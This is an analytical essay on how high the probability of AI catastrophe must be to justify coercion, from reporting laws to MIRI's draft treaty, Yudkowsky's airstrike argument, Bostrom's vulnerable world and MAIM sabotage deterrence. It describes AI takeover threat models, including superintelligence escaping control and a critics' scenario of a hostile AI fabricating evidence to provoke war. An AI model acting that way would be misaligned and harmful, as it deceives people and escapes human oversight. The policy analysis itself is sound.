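# Catastrophe probability and the justification of coercive enforcement against AI development

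## What coercive enforcement would mean and what a risk estimate measures

Many people who build or study advanced AI think it could cause a catastrophe in which most or all people die or humanity permanently loses control of its future. The main worry is that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might pursue aims that its makers never intended and could not correct. Several companies are openly trying to build one. If such a project might kill everyone, how likely must that be before others may stop it by force?

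Coercive enforcement means making an AI developer or a state comply through measures that range from compulsory inspection and penalties to sanctions, sabotage and military force. Governments already use the milder forms. The question of whether coercion is justified drew wide attention in 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a measure at the extreme end of this range. He argued in *TIME* that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

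### From reporting duties to air strikes

At the mild end, a government requires companies in its jurisdiction to report to it. In California, developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The attorney general can impose civil penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a similar federal duty. The penalty in its July 2026 version reaches $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

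A regulator that distrusts the reports can carry out its own inspections. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models and to get access to the models for evaluation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

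Inspecting a site in another country normally requires that country's consent, and so a treaty. The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt work towards superintelligence. Before a member could begin even a medium-sized training run, inspectors from both leading countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Members could also request challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would approve these by consensus, so either country could block one.

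Fines and licence bans come next, and again a government imposes them on a company. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The ceiling for refusing information or access is 1% or €7.5 million. Under a licence ban, a developer loses the product itself. The MONITOR Act, another American bill, would forbid the release of an advanced model without prior approval, and the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three bills.

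Chip export controls let a government restrict AI development in other countries. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted sales of the machines and software for making them. It aimed to slow a rival's technology, especially military technology, rather than to avert a catastrophe, but enforcement meant to avert one would use the same instrument. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would use export controls mainly against states that had not joined. MIRI argues that a group of countries that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can deter and detect projects elsewhere, even if some states have not signed.

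Sanctions put pressure on a whole state. *Article XII* of MIRI's draft treaty, in the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Except in emergencies, members would have to try such measures before taking what the draft calls Protective Actions: cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A single member could take a Protective Action if it had "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and the Executive Council would review the action.

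A state could sabotage a rival's AI project without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for deterrence between rival powers, describes how. The state's agents could tamper with training data, or its hackers could covertly degrade the training so that the finished system performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm covertly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If that failed, the state might openly attack the cooling systems or a nearby power plant, then the data centre itself, and in dire circumstances assets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary", but notes that no current defence protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centres in March 2026, two in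 the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Those strikes were part of a war and had nothing to do with halting AI development.

Both the severity of enforcement and the target's legal position change along this scale. A company that hides a training run from its regulator breaks the law, and a treaty member that hides one breaks a commitment it made. A state that never signed the treaty has made no such commitment, yet under Article XII members could take the same Protective Actions against it.

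### Why enforcement plans aim at compute

Inspections and bombing both need a target. In nearly all the plans, that target is compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, and the amount of calculation they do.

Compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, talent is hard to measure, and skilled people have civil liberties. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies four properties that make compute governable: large installations are detectable, whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and the supply chain is narrow. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make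 the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre, at New Carlisle in Indiana, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware alone in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. All the power a data centre uses turns into heat, and the chillers that remove it are visible in satellite images. This is the main reason such sites are hard to hide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

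Smaller sites are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip the field uses as a standard unit of computing capacity. Their estimate rests on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner is hiding it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the possibility of hiding data centres on the sea floor.

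MIRI's draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring above 10^22, and confine any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations, so someone cheating with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need nearly two years to reach the banned level. Satellites can reliably detect a cluster only if it has some 600 times as many chips. To find smaller ones, the coalition would depend on sales records, power bills, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

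The limits would also have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now. Their treaty would therefore restrict some research as well as hardware.

### What a probability of catastrophe measures

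There are no past superintelligences whose failures we could count, so a probability of catastrophe is a degree of belief, not a frequency such as the share of flights that crash. Someone who puts it at 10% thinks catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten. Two people with the same evidence can give very different figures. Their figures can also differ because they are answering different questions, three of which matter for enforcement.

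- The **overall probability** is the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe, allowing for the possibility that nobody builds anything dangerous.
- The **conditional probability** is the chance of catastrophe given that someone builds superintelligence soon. Surveys often ask for something of this kind, telling respondents to suppose that AI has come to outperform humans at every task.
- The **added risk** of a project is the chance of catastrophe if that project goes on, minus the chance if it stops and everyone else carries on as they then would.

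These quantities can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose several projects are racing to build superintelligence, and the chance that at least one succeeds soon is 80%. If one does, the chance of catastrophe is 25%; otherwise, AI poses no danger. The conditional probability is then 25%, and the overall probability is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%, which is a very high chance of everyone dying. If a state bombs one project's data centre and the others keep going, the chance that at least one succeeds soon might fall only to 78%. The overall probability would then be 0.78 × 0.25, or 19.5%. The strike would have removed the half a percentage point of risk that the bombed project added, which is one fortieth of the total.

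The risk a project adds depends heavily on what the other projects do. If they had all already stopped under a treaty, the last holdout might account for nearly all of the 20%. The added risk can also be negative. If the bombed project was the most careful in the race, and losing it raises the conditional probability from 25% to 26%, the overall probability becomes 20.3%, slightly higher than before the strike.

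Estimates of the added risk are scarce, but Scher and colleagues give a relevant one, measured in time. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might provide a couple of years. How much risk such a delay removes depends on how people use the time.

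A risk estimate used to justify enforcement must cover the same activity that the enforcement targets. Scher and colleagues ask how governments should respond to a risk of human extinction of around 10%, a figure they attribute to many experts. That figure covers AI development as a whole, and they use it to support a halt that would bind every developer. Justifying the sabotage or bombing of one project would require an estimate of the risk that project adds, which cannot be inferred from the 10% figure.

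### Defence, pre-emptive force and preventive force

The most severe measures raise a question of timing as well as probability. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, distinguishes three uses of force. Defence repels an attack in progress, pre-emptive force prevents an attack that is about to happen, and preventive force deals with a threat expected later. These categories don't indicate how probable the harm is, since a distant threat can be close to certain and an attacker with a raised weapon can still decide not to strike.

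Cutting the power to an AI system that is already attacking people would be defence. Destroying the machines that hold a finished system that is about to attack would be pre-emptive. Destroying a half-built data centre because a model trained there two years later might escape control would be preventive.

People often blur "pre-emptive" and "preventive", but the legal difference matters. Lawyers dispute whether pre-emptive force is lawful, while McMahan calls the illegality of preventive war uncontroversial. He accuses the US government of passing off preventive war as pre-emption in its 2002 National Security Strategy. MIRI's Article XII also uses the term "pre-emptive actions", yet a member could act under it on evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence or "imminently intends" to start. The harm may still be years away at that stage, so a strike would be preventive by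 McMahan's definitions.

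## The case for a global ban backed by force

Most people who would accept preventive strikes on data centres start from support for a ban. They believe that nobody can safely build superintelligence, conclude that a ban must cover the whole world, and then ask what its members should do about a state that keeps building anyway. Yudkowsky made this argument in *TIME* on 29 March 2023, and MIRI has since written it into draft treaties.

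### Yudkowsky's argument

An open letter had just asked AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought such a pause would be better than nothing, but he declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

He wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI in anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He gave no percentage, but he meant that this is the outcome to plan for. Present systems are enormous arrays of numbers whose workings nobody understands, and developers do not know how to make such a system care about living things. An AI that did not care would have no reason to spare people, since it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else. People would lose the resulting conflict, as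 a ten-year-old would lose to a leading chess program. They also could not count on keeping the AI inside its computers, because some laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences sent by email.

Humanity would also get no second try, because nobody would survive to learn from the failure as engineers normally do. Yudkowsky noted that AI research took more than 60 years to reach the systems of 2023, and thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Developers could not plan to stop only when the danger was close, because nobody can calculate where the critical thresholds lie, and a company might cross one without noticing.

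Finally, a superintelligence built by a single project in any country would kill people in every country, so nobody becomes safe by abstaining alone. According to Yudkowsky, many researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because they believe others would continue without them.

Because of these claims, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down every large cluster of AI chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computation allowed for training, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. He could imagine exempting AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and not trained on text from the internet, but he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

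Yudkowsky argued for force because he thought a single project could cause the catastrophe, so a ban that one country could ignore would not prevent it. He also thought that no plan could work if it needed every country's voluntary signature. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he argued, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. This ranking implicitly assumes that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whereas he expected a superintelligence to leave none.

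The conclusion also depends on destroying the cluster preventing the catastrophe, rather than merely delaying it or driving the work into hiding, and the article gives no argument for this. Yudkowsky was describing what survival would take. He did not expect governments to try it, and two days later he wrote that he expected everyone to die.

Some readers took the article as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, a reading Yudkowsky rejected in an addendum of 31 March. He meant that an alliance of states should be ready to destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. In his view, if a nuclear exchange followed, the other side would have started it. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

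Others accused him of calling for violence. He answered that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail and sanctions can starve families. He argued that writers should state such harms openly so that opponents can make the case that a law doesn't justify them. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He thinks many restrictions on house-building are wrong, but does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them. He acknowledges that this distinction does not always match the one between right and wrong. But it does mean that he was proposing action by states under an agreement, not attacks by individuals on AI companies.

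### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The idea that a technology could justify drastic policing predates the dispute over AI moratoria. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept them from drawing a black one.

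Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this early might ban research in nuclear physics, but someone would leak the secret or rediscover it. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. After the first cities were destroyed, it would turn to paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one order breaks down entirely.

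The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, as Bostrom defines it, states cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every serious crime, and no reliable mechanism solves problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

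A general ability to survive such technologies would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. To show how far the policing might go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload video and audio for machines to interpret.

Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He deliberately says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance and world government, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are small. The passage excerpted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* offers only a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance, a reason that other considerations may outweigh. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes another passage, in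 which Bostrom makes the strength of this reason roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. On that account, a 10% probability supports surveillance about a ninth as strongly as a 90% probability does, and there is no set probability above which surveillance becomes justified.

A ban on superintelligence would follow Bostrom's reasoning, but it would be easier to enforce than a ban on homemade nuclear bombs. As long as dangerous AI needs thousands of specialised chips, governments can watch data centres instead of people. But Scher and colleagues warn that, without limits on research, better algorithms would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous too. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Governments might then have to choose between catastrophe and something like the freedom tag.

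### Inspections and sanctions in the draft treaty

Yudkowsky's article named a last resort but gave no procedure for reaching it, and MIRI has since tried to supply one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which MIRI published in May 2025, compared several possible futures, including a lightly regulated world like the present one and a world in which states slow each other's projects by sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. MIRI's researchers judged the risk unacceptable in all of them except "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the capacity to stop dangerous AI work and then use it.

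MIRI wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* in 2025 to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an illustration of what a halt might involve. Its drafters call its numbers best guesses and note that they are not well versed in international law. The treaty would create an agency with an Executive Council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by the treaty's members.

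To enforce the treaty, the agency would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster above the 16-H100 limit into declared facilities, give the agency a register of the chips, and update it every 90 days after that. Splitting a cluster to get under the limit would itself be a violation. Members would also have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead. The drafters point out that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to destroy if a member persists in breaking the treaty. A state that complied would therefore be giving the other members a list of targets, so a suspicious government might hold some chips back.

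The agency could look for hidden chips through challenge inspections, an idea borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member's request or the agency's own analysis could prompt an inspection, but at least eight of the Council's 15 members would have to approve it. No state, including the five permanent members, would have a veto. After approval, the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected state and any state that requested the inspection would have to accept the inspectors. The agency could carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, unless a majority of the Council changed the limit.

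An accused member would have 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

The treaty would restrict non-members from the start by reserving for members any chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during those months it would have to hand over or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment. After it left, the remaining members could still take Protective Actions against it.

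### When a member could use force

The draft treaty does not define the "credible evidence" that Article XII requires. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it presumes that any unauthorised work above the training limits is aimed at building one. The evidence would therefore not need to show that a project was close to building a superintelligence, or even meant to.

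Suppose a state that never joined the agreement trains a model using 3 × 10^24 operations, about as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. That exceeds the limit of 10^24, so any member with credible evidence of the run could invoke Article XII.

Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate. Milder measures would have to come first, except in emergencies or "time-sensitive situations". AI development moves quickly, so a government that wanted to strike would usually find it easy to call its situation time-sensitive.

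During the operation, the acting state would have to limit harm to civilians and essential services wherever practical, "subject to mission requirements". It could not use the operation to take territory, change a regime or pursue wider military aims. At the outset, or as soon as security allowed, it would have to issue a public statement identifying the targets, setting the conditions for stopping, and promising to stop when the targeted party met them. The action would have to end once the agency certified that the dangerous work had ceased, once the targeted party had verifiably given up or destroyed the hardware, or once the acting state itself decided that the threat had abated.

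The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a properly conducted action or treat it as aggression, but a target that had never joined would not have agreed to this.

The Council would have to judge the action only after it had taken place. If it found the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could respond as it would to any other violation, for example by calling for sanctions, but this would not undo any deaths from a mistaken strike. The drafters set short deadlines for disputes in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting. They also accept that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and they appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter.

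None of these enforcement articles specifies a probability of catastrophe. The treaty's preamble expresses alarm at the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone, but enforcement depends on observable facts such as the size of a training run. In effect, governments would settle the question of risk once, when they joined. This is practical because inspectors can count chips but cannot measure a probability. However, judging whether an action is proportionate still requires some estimate of the harm it would prevent, and the draft offers no way to make one. A modest violation by a state far behind the leaders and a final push toward superintelligence by the world's most advanced laboratory could both meet the condition for Protective Actions, although the risk they add would differ enormously.

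### What MIRI changed in November 2025 and May 2026

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 keeps Article XII almost word for word. The main changes concern who decides.

| | Draft treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states | At first, the United States and China |
| Challenge inspections | A majority approves | All Council members must agree |
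| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Developers' governments report them in advance; 30 days without a reply counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve them in writing |
| Transfers of AI chips | 14 days' notice | 14 days' notice and approval |
| Protective Actions | The Council reviews them and reports to all members | The Council reviews them |

Scher and colleagues chose the smaller Council because the United States and China dominate AI, and no agreement could work without both. But each could then veto inspections as well as sanctions on itself. If China did so over a suspected hidden data centre, the United States would have only its own intelligence, whatever pressure it could apply alone, and Article XII, which it could invoke without anyone's permission. The new version therefore weakens the steps between suspicion and force in the relationship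 that matters most. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification efforts and giving both everything the coalition's technical body learns.

The veto would also affect the review of Protective Actions. Since the Council decides by consensus, it would seem to need American agreement to find that an American strike had been unnecessary. A smaller country that carried out a strike would have no such protection.

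The case for the agreement starts from a weaker premise than Yudkowsky's. Scher and colleagues do not think developers are on course to make superintelligence safe, but they consider a 10% chance of extinction reason enough for the agreement. They point out that governments already impose strict safeguards, such as those in the nuclear industry, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument for stringent regulation but a weaker one for air strikes, which risk war in a way that closing a domestic reactor does not.

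In its May 2026 summary of the agreement, MIRI keeps the same terms but puts more weight on restraint. It stresses that members would have no duty to enforce the ban on non-members and would only have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures that others took. It describes military action as a measure for extreme cases and the agreement as a way to avert war. MIRI argues that states that grasp the danger might attack AI projects whether or not a treaty exists, and that the agreement would give them other options: verification that works without trust, a procedure for disputes and an orderly way to withdraw. This argument is plausible if governments are already alarmed enough to strike. If they are not, Article XII might make force more likely, since it would give them a ground for using it that other members had promised to accept.

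### Objections and replies

Most treaties bind only the states that sign them. Critics of Yudkowsky's *TIME* article therefore objected that bombing a non-member does not enforce a treaty, because the target has broken no promise and the members have merely agreed among themselves to attack it. In his addendum, Yudkowsky accepted the point about signatories and called such an alliance extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. He thinks that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. But no treaty had authorised the strike, so it is at best a precedent for one state acting alone. His underlying argument is that force is necessary because a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth is just as dangerous when its owner has not signed the treaty.

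On this view a state's consent hardly matters, which has some uncomfortable results. One critic imagined a poor country that trains an AI to find a cure for a local disease and faces bombing for breaking a rule that other countries wrote. Under MIRI's texts, that country could join and seek an exemption, since the treaty body may permit training for medical purposes. If it stayed out, it would have no right to the chips.

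Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join a coalition led by the United States and China, which could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure and could sanction those that refused to join. This would leave fewer non-members to strike. But some members would have signed under pressure, so their signatures would be weaker evidence that they had freely accepted the rules.

A second group of objections concerned nuclear war. Yudkowsky clarified that he did not want nuclear strikes, but a conventional strike on a nuclear power could still lead to a nuclear exchange, and he openly accepts that risk. Some critics granted that accepting it might make sense for someone almost certain of extinction from AI, but not for anyone who thought extinction much less likely.

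They also doubted that governments would ever face such a stark choice. Leaders who feared AI enough to risk nuclear war would surely also spend vast sums on safety research and cut a defiant state off from chips. The probability of catastrophe would then already be lower than it was in 2023, and the case for a strike would be weaker. MIRI's texts partly address this objection by putting export controls and sanctions before force. The hard case is a nuclear-armed state that already has all the chips it needs. Sanctions might work too slowly against it, and Article XII would let members skip them when time was short.

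Bad intelligence makes the danger worse. Critics suggested that a hostile AI could provoke a war by fabricating evidence of a secret data centre, and ordinary errors by intelligence agencies could do the same. A challenge inspection could test the evidence if the accused country belonged to the coalition, but a non-member would have no duty to admit inspectors. The evidence would therefore be hardest to check in the countries where the coalition had the fewest alternatives to force.

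Supporters of the ban hope that the threat of a strike would make strikes unnecessary. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes deterrence as central to the treaty's effectiveness. Critics replied that whoever makes such a threat may have to carry it out. Suppose that China gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and threatened to bomb American data centres if it refused. American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands. They might speed up their AI work and move it somewhere bombs could not reach. At the deadline, China would have to either back down and lose its credibility or strike and risk a nuclear war. A coalition that threatened a nuclear-armed non-member could face the same choice.

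Yudkowsky replied that states should announce well in advance what they will use force to prevent. He most wanted to avoid a situation in which Russia, say, believed that its nuclear threats would make the allies back down, while the allies believed that they had to strike regardless. He blamed a similar lack of clarity for both world wars. MIRI gives a related reason for its draft agreement to spell out Protective Actions, which comparable agreements often leave implicit.

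Clear warnings reduce the risk of war by misunderstanding. They are much less effective against a government that understands the threat but carries on because it does not believe that AI is so dangerous. A warning also does not justify a strike. Yudkowsky noted that the allies should be explicit even if they were mistaken about the danger, so the argument for clarity does not support their belief that AI is dangerous. He also wrote that threatening such things without having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. By that standard, supporters of the ban have to justify the strike itself, including the people it would kill and the war it might start, even if they hope deterrence will make it unnecessary.

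## The case for threatening a rival's AI projects

MIRI's treaty depends on governments agreeing that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, whereas the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* requires only that they distrust one another. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now heads AI at Meta. They argue that any state racing to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation can deter it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could expect to survive retaliation if it launched a nuclear attack.

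Their paper predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. It also advises governments to accept this standoff and make it more stable, because they would be safer in it than in an unrestrained race. Even if the prediction is right, the advice could be wrong, since states often do things they have no right to do.

### Two reasons to fear a rival's project

The argument starts from AI systems that do AI research. If thousands of copies of such a system worked on its successors at many times human speed, a project might make a decade's progress in about a year. A rival that began a few months behind could by then be too far behind to catch up.

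The leading state might then lose control of the system it had built, which would endanger every country, including the rival. Or it might keep control and use the system to develop weapons and cyberattacks that nobody else could resist, and perhaps to locate the submarines that guarantee nuclear retaliation. Either outcome would endanger the rival, so it has a reason to stop the project even without knowing which is more likely. It would have to act early, because a state with a working superintelligence could probably protect it. An attack that early would be preventive by McMahan's definition.

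The fear of domination assumes that a lead in AI would become a lead in power, which several writers doubt. Oscar Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal. A government can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to retaliate with. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, adds that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, though Russia has had every incentive to try in Ukraine. But that record comes from human hackers, so it is weak evidence about a far more capable system. The essay argues more convincingly that even a very capable AI has no reliable way into a physically disconnected system.

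These doubts would prevent an attack only if the frightened government shared them. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone built superintelligence, by which he means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. But China would have to see the danger coming, and influential people there seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

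### From espionage to open attack

A state would begin with espionage, because it cannot deter a project it knows nothing about. If it found a project it considered threatening, it could move on to the covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes described earlier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so they believe states already live under something like MAIM. Delaney thinks a desperate state might go further, by assassinating leading researchers, using tactical nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure, or setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continental United States. He expects each step to be much less likely than the milder ones before it.

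A gradual escalation would give the target chances to back down. It could also go wrong, and so *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out several conditions for keeping the standoff stable:

- Each side should know in advance how the other would escalate, so that it does not mistake sabotage of an AI project for the opening of a general war.
- States should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.
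- Rivals should be able to see enough of each other's projects to avoid attacking a harmless one. AI systems might eventually carry out inspections, confirming that a project respects agreed limits without revealing its secrets.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence breaks down because the two threats have different triggers. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack because of what its rival is building. It has to judge how far along the project is, what the finished system could do and what the rival would do with it, and it could be wrong about any of these.

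### What the probability of catastrophe contributes

Yudkowsky's case for force rests almost entirely on the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone. Under the argument for MAIM, a state may have a strong motive to attack even if that probability is low.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government sees a 5% chance that its rival would lose control of a superintelligence, and a 40% chance that the rival would dominate everyone else if it kept control. The chance of either outcome is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40, or 43%. If new safety research led the government to lower its estimate of losing control to 1%, the total would be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.40, or about 41%. The motive for attack would hardly change, even though the estimated chance of losing control had fallen by four fifths. The chance of domination would rise slightly, from 38% to about 40%, because the rival would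 be more likely to have a superintelligence that obeyed it.

The case for threats can therefore survive a low estimate of catastrophe, but it no longer justifies the same costs. Domination by a foreign government would be terrible for many people, but it is not a catastrophe in the sense of everyone dying or humanity losing control of its future. The harm would fall mainly on the governments and peoples that lost power, and the winner's allies might see no harm at all. An argument that nearly any cost is acceptable to prevent human extinction does not apply to preserving one country's position.

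The justification also depends on what the attacker does next. A state that sabotages its rival may reduce the risk to everyone if it also halts its own work. If it keeps building, it has mostly changed who is likely to reach superintelligence first. It could then honestly say that it was protecting itself, but it could not fairly claim to be saving humanity, however likely it thought catastrophe was.

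### *Superpowers and AGI* and strikes on China

Discussions of MAIM often focus on China attacking a leading American project. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, considered the reverse. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what Washington and Beijing would do if both were pursuing it, if one were close to having it, if only one had it, and if both did.

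Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific programme. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leading state's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He notes that conventional munitions can destroy data centres, but a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

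The United States leads China by some months in the most capable models, but Stokes considers the possibility of a surprise Chinese breakthrough. *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (The Star, 2026) reports that in that case he would want the American government to consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on data centres before China develops AGI. Officials would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

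The report's published recommendation is for officials to run an exercise to explore in what circumstances, and by what means, Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. That is narrower than a call to bomb China, which is how several headlines made it sound. The exercise might well persuade officials that a strike would be a mistake. If nobody knows which building to hit or what would count as proof, it is also better to discover that before a crisis. But Chinese officials who learn that American agencies are selecting targets may not find it very reassuring that this is only an exercise.

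The probability of human extinction plays little part in this case for intervention. *Superpowers and AGI* lists a large-scale loss of control as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power, along with economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political effects. But the reason to intervene is that China might develop AGI first. An American project with the same chance of escaping control would not be a target, and the United States would presumably continue its own work after a strike.

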